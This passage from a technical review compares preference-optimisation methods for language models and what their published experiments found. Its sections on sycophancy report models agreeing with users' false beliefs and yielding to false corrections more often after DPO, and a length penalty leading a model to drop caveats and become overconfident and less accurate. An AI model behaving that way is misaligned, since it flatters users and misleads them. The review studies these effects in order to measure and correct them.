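|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
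| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one bonus for all | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 0.122 | 381 | 0.097 |

R-DPO shortened answers the most, but its gap turned negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new preference for short answers. SamPO made answers longer than DPO did. It adjusts how the loss counts tokens but leaves the labellers' preference for length in the data. Group-DRO changed almost nothing, because no group of labellers had the opposite preference. It did little better on the planted names, removing 4% to 18% of the shift.

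### One bias in place of another

R-DPO with the stronger length penalty (α = 0.02) cut the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO in the same set of runs. The policy could no longer gain votes through longer answers, and apparently relied more on formatting.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in reinforcement learning in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed without the penalty. Leaving out caveats reduces the length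 penalty and can also raise the reward model's score, because reward models tend to favour confident answers. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether correcting a reward model's bias will improve the policy without introducing another bias. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. The reward model, the correction and the results on the fixed set are the same, even when the evaluator knows the true reward. After optimisation, one policy has improved cleanly, one has improved but picked up a new bias, one has swapped one bias for another without improving, and one has become worse through overcorrection. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to compare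 what the policy writes with and without the correction, and measure other features as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish a clean success.

BA-DPO has not met this standard either. Ferrara and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy on stored pairs. They did measure length and Markdown in new answers, but not confidence or agreement with the user. Their experiment with names shows that a bias can persist when nobody declares the attribute behind it. When they gave BA-DPO only the gender-coded attribute, black-coded names stayed at 98.6%, and the method removed just 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names. The policy concentrated on names that were both black-coded and woman-coded, so the undeclared preference for black-coded names also helped maintain the declared preference for woman-coded ones.

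Bharadwaj and colleagues change the data instead of the loss, by adding pairs in which one response has a biased feature and the other lacks it. Reward models trained on these pairs matched human preferences more closely without losing overall accuracy. The method still requires someone to identify the biased features beforehand.

### Agreement with the user

An attribute can depend on the prompt as well as the response. One example is agreement with a user's mistaken belief, a form of *sycophancy*. A bias towards such agreement can favour opposite claims for different users. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it. If the labels favour agreement in average log-odds, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them, then the learned reward also favours agreement, and mild optimisation makes the policy agree more. The average log-odds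 can favour correction even when labellers prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief, researchers wrote such a belief into factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The test shows that the reward models are biased, but not that labellers caused the bias.

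Their proposed correction subtracts just enough reward from agreement with false claims that the policy agrees with them as often as the reference model does. They derived it mathematically but did not train a model with it. BA-DPO makes the same choice by default, and both methods leave the policy sycophantic if the reference model already is.

Sycophancy can also enter through DPO when the labels do not favour it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training. They asked it questions that it could answer correctly, then told it in 11 ways that it was wrong or might be. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet in the DPO data, agreement was slightly rarer among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.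 When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

The difference came from who wrote the responses. In about half the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a model with a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the effect of the writers' sycophancy is hard to separate from the effect of their size.

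Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum suggests why this happens. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the formula gives more weight to responses that the first model is more likely to write than the second. The policy therefore moves towards whatever distinguishes the first model's writing from the second's, including habits that no labeller would notice in a single pair. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, which doesn't use the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase.

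BA-DPO would be hard to apply here, because it needs an attribute that someone can identify in the responses. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged, but the model remained about as sycophantic. They suggest taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by having a judge select from a large pool.

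## How the quality of stored responses limits the model

A preference label can be correct even when both answers are poor. Suppose two stories about a bear both leave out the seal that the prompt asked for, and a labeller rightly picks the one with fewer spelling mistakes. DPO treats this pair as it would a pair of excellent stories, because its loss depends only on the difference between their rewards. Even perfectly accurate labels therefore cannot show that a dataset's answers are bad.

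Two studies have measured how much the quality of stored responses matters, and their results appear to disagree. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how good the trained model becomes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, improved a model with pairs in which even the chosen response came from a weaker model. Both groups ran their main experiments on the same starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

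### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues gathered several responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then trained the Tülu model with DPO at β = 0.1, varying which tiers supplied the chosen and rejected responses.

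The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average score on four other tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).

| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback: win rate | Other four | Open Assistant 2: win rate | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 68.3 | 15.2 | 63.1 |
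| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 68.6 | 17.0 | 64.5 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 70.4 | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 71.2 | 20.9 | 65.5 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 69.9 | 19.2 | 65.3 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 69.9 | 19.3 | 65.7 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 69.1 | 19.6 | 65.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response varied the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%, even though the rejected tiers covered a wider range of reward-model scores (5.3 points on average, versus 4.0 for the chosen tiers). This may be because, under the formula for the DPO optimum, text that is rare among the chosen responses gets little weight whichever poor examples the developer rejects.

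The difference is much smaller outside AlpacaEval. With UltraFeedback, higher-quality chosen responses added 2.9 points on the other four tests, and lower-quality rejected responses added about 2. Pan and colleagues saw no steady trend as they varied the rejected response, but on UltraFeedback the win rate, MMLU and IFEval scores all fell with each improvement in the rejected response's quality. The Open Assistant 2 results support their conclusion better. The quality of the chosen response made a difference of 2.4 points on the other four tests, while the quality of the rejected response had no consistent effect.

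Low-quality chosen responses can also do harm that the win rate does not show. Training on low-over-worst pairs from Open Assistant 2 raised the win rate slightly, but the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.5.

These experiments measure quality by the score a response gets from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. This reward model comes from the makers of the Skywork collection, whose labels favour lists, so responses may reach the best tier partly because of their formatting. If AlpacaEval's judge also favours lists, that would help explain why the quality of chosen responses had its largest effect on that benchmark. Pan and colleagues defend their choice of reward model with a test on 10,000 prompts where it and an AI judge ranked the responses differently. DPO on the reward model's rankings produced a better model than DPO on the judge's. This shows that the scores are useful for training, though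 they may still be biased.

### Chosen quality and the size of the gap

If the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two. The first table gives some evidence that the gap is not the main cause. Low-over-worst pairs had a larger average gap than best-over-high pairs (3.6 points against 2.3) but produced a much lower win rate.

Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two influences. In two of them, they kept another dataset's chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones.

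| Average score of chosen response | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Better chosen responses added 8.7 points with the gap held at about 3.5, and 7.1 points with it held at about 1.4. These datasets all have a clear average gap, so the results do not show what happens when the two responses are nearly equal and DPO has little to learn from.

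### Stored chosen responses with fresh rejected ones

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the stored responses when every chosen response is stored and every rejected response is newly sampled from the policy.

The DPO gradient weights each pair by β times a σ factor, which is about one half while the two implicit rewards are close. The rejected response is a random sample from the policy, so its average contribution to the gradient is proportional to

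Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum over all responses is zero because their probabilities always add up to one. If a policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, a step against A lowers the log-odds of A by 0.1 units, and a step against B raises them by 0.9 units. A turns up nine times as often, so the steps cancel on average.

What remains is β/2 times ∇ log π(chosen | x), which is the direction of supervised fine-tuning. The next term in the approximation restores a weak pull towards the reference model, so DPO behaves roughly as if it were minimising

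(β/2) · [supervised loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The approximation gets worse as training proceeds. Once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 1, the σ factor is 0.27 instead of one half, which shrinks DPO's updates but has no equivalent in supervised fine-tuning. The cancellation also requires the rejected responses to be unselected samples from the policy. If a judge picks the loser from several fresh responses, as in online DPO, the rejected responses no longer follow the policy's distribution and their contribution may not average out.

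Pan and colleagues tested the prediction with the best-tier responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses had a win rate of 37.6%, against 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Across all five tests and both datasets, DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point. The two methods therefore perform similarly, as the theorem predicts, though probably not identically.

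Comparing these runs with the earlier ones suggests that bad stored answers can be useful as rejected responses. With the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 71.2 on the other four tests when the rejected responses came from the worst tier and 68.6 when they were newly sampled from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses, averaged 68.1.

### Adding a few fresh responses

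In another experiment on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues replaced part of the stored data with pairs containing a fresh response. When the chosen responses came from the best tier, replacing 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poorer, the same change raised it from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% gave no further improvement in either case. They conclude that fresh responses add to the benefit of good stored data but cannot make up for poor data.

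The cause of the gain is uncertain, because some of it may come from better chosen responses. The starting model wrote all the fresh responses before training began, eight for each selected prompt, and the reward model picked the best of the eight. Whichever scored higher, that response or the stored chosen one, became the chosen response, and the other became the rejected response.

The smaller gain is also uncertain. The paper gives the poorer dataset an average chosen score of −4.18, which belongs to the medium tier, but uses the low tier's win rate of 25.8% as the baseline. Measured from the medium tier's 26.7%, the gain is only 1 point.

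### Learning from two weak responses

Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones it learned from. Geng and colleagues found cases where a model does. Their *delta learning hypothesis* holds that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if the better response is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would make the model worse.

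The first test of the idea used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word made a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers hardly changed the original average.

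DPO can make a feature far more common in a model's responses than it is in the training data. Suppose that 30% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones have some good feature, independently of each other. When only one response in a pair has the feature, that response is the chosen one 63% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the feature by about 220. A model that initially showed the feature in half its responses would then show it in 99.5% of them, even though most of the chosen responses lacked it. The headings experiment shows that the same amplification can ruin a model's writing when the feature is undesirable in large amounts.

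For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data. In the original recipe, strong models respond to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the responses, at a cost of about $10,000 for the scoring. The new recipe needs only two small models from the same family and always marks the larger model's response as chosen. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen writer's own average | Trained model's average |
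|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs matched training on the original data. However, a teacher that is weak on average can still be strong on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scores twice as high as the starting model on the mathematics benchmark MATH, so the Tülu model could have improved there by imitating it. The gain on GSM8K is harder to explain by imitation, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 and the starting model 76.0, yet training on the smaller model's pairs raised the score to 79.8.

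Model size also worked well as a substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the best weak pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

In a control experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when they instead used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses. The direction of the preference therefore affected performance, but only slightly.

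Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model can be pictured as an arrow that is more accurate the closer it points to the truth. Training moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. That difference points towards the truth on balance, however inaccurate both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in many dimensions these seldom line up with the student's own. Training must still stop before the errors build up.

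### How large a difference, and between which models

In a further test, Geng and colleagues built preference data from all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. They found that results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also improved results, but only until the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained.

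Training on pairs in which the preferred response was better than the rejected one did not always help. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the Tülu model worse than before training and made both responses in a pair less likely. The researchers suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

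Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea on reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. DPO on pairs of unchecked solutions from two weak models worked about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on the weak model's solutions made the trained model worse. When the model writing the rejected solutions was kept the same, using a stronger model to write the chosen ones hardly changed the mathematics results but steadily improved results in science and programming.

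However, Lee and colleagues also found gains when they marked an incorrect solution as chosen and a correct one as rejected. All four combinations of correct and incorrect answers raised the mathematics average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. They argue that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer, but some of the gain may instead come from preference training in general rather than the difference in quality.

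### What open models did with it

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model whose preference data pair responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B on 200,000 prompts. A development version of the model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. This supports the claim that a model can still learn from comparisons after imitation has stopped helping. It does not show that a model can learn from a weaker one, because Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks.

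*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on this type of data. At first, DPO lowered its accuracy. The model sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and the mechanism that spreads work among them was disrupting these choices. With that mechanism off, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning, so the training settings probably caused the initial drop in accuracy, not the preference pairs.

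When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the model being trained can also learn to tell which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. If the larger model writes the chosen responses and uses lists in 80% of them, while the smaller model uses lists in 30% of its responses, a rule that picks the answer with a list, and guesses when both or neither have one, finds the chosen response 75% of the time. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues tested this risk with several pairs of models. For one pair, formatting was enough to tell the two models' mathematics answers apart almost perfectly, even with length excluded.

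Their results for trained models contradict those of Geng and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge, but lost 0.1 points when two fixed models wrote the responses to the same prompts. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with responses from a single pair of models, so the OLMo model's small size is not an obvious explanation. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models tested, which suggests that a lack of variety in the responses' sources was part of the problem. The scores were still well below those with judged data.

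A model can also learn behaviours from preference pairs that benchmark averages don't show. Blank and colleagues rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data, using Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. After DPO on this data, the model gave in to users' false corrections more than twice as often as before. Tülu 3's original preference data had slightly reduced this behaviour.

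Training a model to prefer a larger model's responses over those of a smaller model from the same family can make it perform worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses over those of its 3-billion-parameter relative lowered a stronger student model's score by 1.3 points on a question-answering test. In most of the study's pairs, both responses were wrong, so the reference answers could not be used to confirm that the larger model's response was better.

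### Where the findings conflict

The fine-tuning theorem applies when the rejected response is a fresh sample from the policy. DPO then mostly imitates the chosen response, so a weak chosen response makes the model worse. The reversed control from Geng and colleagues fits this prediction, since the model got worse when trained to prefer a weaker model's responses to its own. Delta learning applies when the rejected response comes from a model even weaker than the one that wrote the chosen response. Training on the difference between the two can then make the model's responses better than either.

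The results on the size of the gap are also compatible. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from widening a gap that was already large, and Pan and colleagues may have tested only large gaps. This is hard to confirm because the two groups measured the gap differently, one with GPT-4o's five-point scale and the other with a reward model's scores.

The two studies disagree more clearly about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit. In Pan and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, moving from high-quality chosen responses to the best ones still raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.6 points, but raised the average of the other four tests by only 0.8. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from AlpacaEval, whose judge may share the reward model's preferences. To test this directly, researchers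 could train one model on each set of pairs and have people compare the models' answers without knowing which data produced them.

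## Experiments comparing fresh and stored responses

A developer with a fixed set of labelled pairs can train the policy on them directly, or fit a reward model to them and train the policy on that model's scores for fresh responses. The second method takes more compute but usually produces a better policy, which is puzzling because it adds no new human judgments.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, fresh samples give new information about the environment. A robot that tries a new grip finds out whether the cup falls, which its old recordings may not show. A language model trained against a reward model gets only a prediction of how good its new response is. Tang and colleagues point out that fresh sampling might have little advantage if errors in the reward model are what limits training.

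### One loss, two sources of responses

To study this with known true preferences, they trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google language model, on human comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. They then used this *golden* model to relabel four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue sets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

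The policies were much smaller, with 770 million parameters. In the offline arm, a policy learned directly from the golden labels. In the online arm, a *proxy* preference model of the same size first learned from those labels, then labelled pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated. Both arms used the IPO loss. Every policy started from supervised fine-tuning on all the responses in the four datasets, both chosen and rejected, so the stored responses resembled what the policy would have generated.

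The golden model also compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline trained online against the golden model itself. Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from its starting point, since a policy might otherwise look better only because its settings had let it move further.

For both online and offline policies, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell, as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. At the same divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

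Two features of the design favoured the offline arm. It learned from the golden labels themselves, while the online arm had only an imitation of them. The researchers also pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but ran the online arm with one fixed configuration. However, they did not equalise computation. Online training had to fit a second model and generate text throughout, so we cannot tell from the experiment which method is better for a given amount of computation.

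### The same data in a different order

One possible explanation is coverage. A policy that changes during training produces many kinds of responses, including good ones that the stored dataset may lack. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 per step for 4,000 steps) and using them as an offline dataset.

Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting policy receives the same updates. The researchers confirmed this, although losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge. They then shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, responses and labels. If coverage were the whole explanation, the shuffled dataset should have worked as well as online training. It was little better than the ordinary stored data on three of the four datasets, and came close to online training only on the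 Chatbot Arena data.

Shuffling breaks the match between the policy and the pairs it learns from. Early in training, the policy trains on pairs that later versions of it generated and that it would rarely generate itself. Near the end, it trains on corrections for mistakes it no longer makes. The match does not have to be exact, however. A small amount of shuffling did not change performance, which dropped only when the order was badly disturbed.

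The proxy model also labelled the shuffled pairs, so its labels alone cannot explain the advantage of online training.

### Excellent responses that taught little

The stored responses might also have been too poor to learn from. To check, Tang and colleagues used a policy that had finished online training, with a very high win rate, to write two new responses to every prompt. They labelled these pairs with the golden model and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy improved only slightly on its starting point and performed far worse than the policy that wrote the data.

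In theory, this should not happen, because the ideal IPO policy improves on whatever policy wrote the responses. But the theory assumes that the data cover every possible response, and a finished policy writes only within a narrow range. Pairs of its responses rank one excellent response above another and contain little information about the mediocre responses that the new policy still writes.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that improving the chosen responses helped a great deal. The two results are compatible because their best dataset paired excellent responses with poor ones, whereas both responses here came from the same strong policy. Geng and colleagues had a similar failure when they labelled a 72-billion-parameter model's responses as better than those of its 32-billion-parameter relative.

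In one further dataset, each pair contained a response from step 800 of online training and one from step 4,000. The two differed clearly in quality, but using these pairs did not improve offline training. Results did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The original stored data were also hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had learned to write in the same way. Offline training therefore worked best when its data resembled the data from the first stage of online training.

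### Better classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also judge pairs of responses, using its implicit rewards. A dedicated preference model might be a better judge, and so give the online policy better guidance than the offline policy can extract from the labels.

The preference models were more accurate, ranking about 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. Tang and colleagues suggest that expressing a preference through the probabilities of two whole responses is harder than taking both as input and outputting one number. Both arms have the same stored labels, but a preference model extracts more information from them and fresh responses let the policy benefit, which partly explains the puzzle.

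Among offline policies, accuracy in judging the stored pairs had little correlation with win rate. Offline policies judged 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

Suppose a policy initially gives a chosen and a rejected response a probability of 1% each, and after offline training gives them 0.1% and 0.001%. It now ranks the pair correctly, with the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, but it writes the chosen response only a tenth as often. Almost 2% of its probability has moved to other responses that may never have been compared. Tang and colleagues saw this pattern. The stored winning responses became less likely in both arms, and fell more steeply offline.

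Online training can correct this kind of drift. If probability moves to a bad response, the policy starts to generate that response, and the preference model can give it a low score. The same process explains why online policies rank stored pairs poorly. Once a policy has learned to avoid a response, that response disappears from its training data, so training never requires the policy to rank a fixed set of pairs well.

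None of the policies could rank pairs of their own responses better than chance, although an ideal policy could. Even the online policies were therefore far from the theoretical optimum.

### Other losses and larger models

IPO lowers the probability of the rejected response as well as raising that of the chosen one, which might have caused the problems with offline training. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better response. Online training still did better, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training did about as well or slightly better.

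With this loss, however, the shuffled data worked nearly as well as online training. Imitating a good response makes that response more likely at any stage of training, so the order of the data probably matters less. The evidence against coverage therefore applies only to losses that contrast two responses.

With larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, shuffled online data also came much closer to online training on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the original stored data shrank more slowly. Larger policies may be better at learning from responses they would not currently write. If so, coverage would explain more of the difference in today's models than it did at 770 million parameters. However, the researchers also shortened training and used smaller batches for the larger policies, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

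### When the best responses are unlikely

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh responses are worth generating. Their simplest test used artificial responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward. They compared a reward whose best responses were rare under the reference model with one whose best responses were common. Sampling small batches from recent policies sped up learning in both cases, but old samples did much less harm when the best responses were common.

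The researchers then fine-tuned language models on three tasks in which only response length mattered. They trained the policy with PPO against a reward model fitted to stored pairs.

| Task | Best response | Stored responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the reference model's | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Close to the average length | Similar to the reference model's | Little effect |
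| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% cut short | Faster learning, with larger gaps than in Min Length |

In Mode Length, the reference model already writes many responses of nearly the right length, so training doesn't have to change it much. In the other two tasks, the policy has to learn to give responses that the reference model seldom gives, and each new batch contains responses from the policy as trained so far.

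Tajwar and colleagues found the same benefit using REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. They argue that real preference data usually resemble the harder tasks, because labellers favour responses much longer than those the reference model learned from. In that case, though, a model that reaches a high reward faster may also learn the labellers' bias faster.

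These experiments varied freshness only a little, because even the oldest samples in the PPO runs were far fresher than those in a public dataset. Old samples were also less harmful when the method corrected for their age. PPO, which makes this correction, could make eight updates on each batch without losing performance. Online best-of-N, which doesn't, improved with two updates per batch instead of one, but could get worse with many more.

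Tajwar and colleagues also compared online and offline DPO. Online DPO learned faster and got better results in Min Length and Skew Length, and it also beat PPO in both. In Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, such as a response that a policy often gives. Tajwar and colleagues use the term to explain why some training methods move probability faster than others.

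Let p be the current policy and q the best policy under the penalised objective. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(p ‖ q), which averages over responses that the current policy generates. Supervised training on good stored responses minimises KL(q ‖ p), which averages over responses that the best policy would generate. Both divergences are zero only when p equals q, but real training stops before that point, so the two methods can produce different policies.

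For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, one gradient step of size η changes the score of response y by

- supervised training: η · [q(y) − p(y)]
- reinforcement learning: η · p(y) · [log(q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p ‖ q)]

Suppose responses A and B are equally good and C is bad. The policy currently writes C most of the time and B hardly ever. With η = 1, a single step has the following effect:

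| Response | Best policy | Current policy | After a supervised step | After a reinforcement learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 49% | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| B (good) | 49% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| C (bad) | 2% | 78% | 55% | 45% |

The supervised step raises B by a larger factor than A, because B is further below its target. This is *mode-covering*, meaning that the step moves the policy towards covering every good response. The reinforcement learning step is *mode-seeking*. It multiplies each change by p(y), so it mostly promotes A, the good response that the policy already gives fairly often. It removes more of C's probability than the supervised step does, but leaves the policy with less variety among good responses.

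Offline DPO is also mode-seeking in this analysis. When it lowers the probability of a rejected response, much of that probability moves to the responses the policy already produces most often. Mode-seeking can therefore help explain why DPO beats supervised imitation, as it did in Tajwar and colleagues' tests on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, but not why online DPO beats offline DPO. The responses in the preference pairs matter for that second comparison. If the stored data lacks the policy's most likely response, offline DPO may make that response more likely whether or not it is good.

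The model and the data also affect whether the freed probability reaches the chosen response. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, DPO made both stored responses less likely. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to the greater contrast between UltraFeedback's responses, which came from models of different abilities.

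### Fresh responses with new judgments

Fresh sampling can help more when the judge adds information that the stored labels lack. Guo and colleagues tested online DPO, IPO and SLiC (another loss that contrasts two responses) on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, with a language model as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the online version of each method to its offline version about 66% of the time on average.

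This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. The online policy also received new labels from a separate model, and those labels may have been better than the stored ones. Tang and colleagues' design avoids this problem.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, reports a comparison of PPO and DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. The review attributes DPO's weaker result to its dependence on stored responses, but PPO also uses a different loss, so the figures cannot show how much of its advantage comes from sampling fresh responses.

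Later comparisons also favour online methods, but show that some need more labelling or longer training. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), every online method except PPO levelled off at a higher win rate than offline DPO. Online methods that learned from an AI judge's choice between two responses needed three to five times as many judgments as those that learned from its numerical scores. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that online DPO, IPO and SLiC needed much longer training. Final win rates do not account for this extra labelling or computation.

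### How often the responses need refreshing

Refreshing the responses at every update is expensive, and doing so less often may be enough. *BPO* (2024) proposes keeping the policy close to the model that wrote its latest training data. The method collected data only twice, yet it clearly beat offline DPO and at least matched fully on-policy DPO on two tasks. But it changed the reference model as well as the sampling schedule, so the gains may not be due entirely to fresh data.

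Lanchantin and colleagues varied the schedule more systematically, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model wrote all the responses for the offline runs before training began. In every run, an automatic checker labelled responses to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model labelled responses to ordinary user requests. The comparison is therefore not affected by a change of labeller or by a mismatch between the stored data and the starting model.

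The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the score on Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge to assess open-ended answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
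|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
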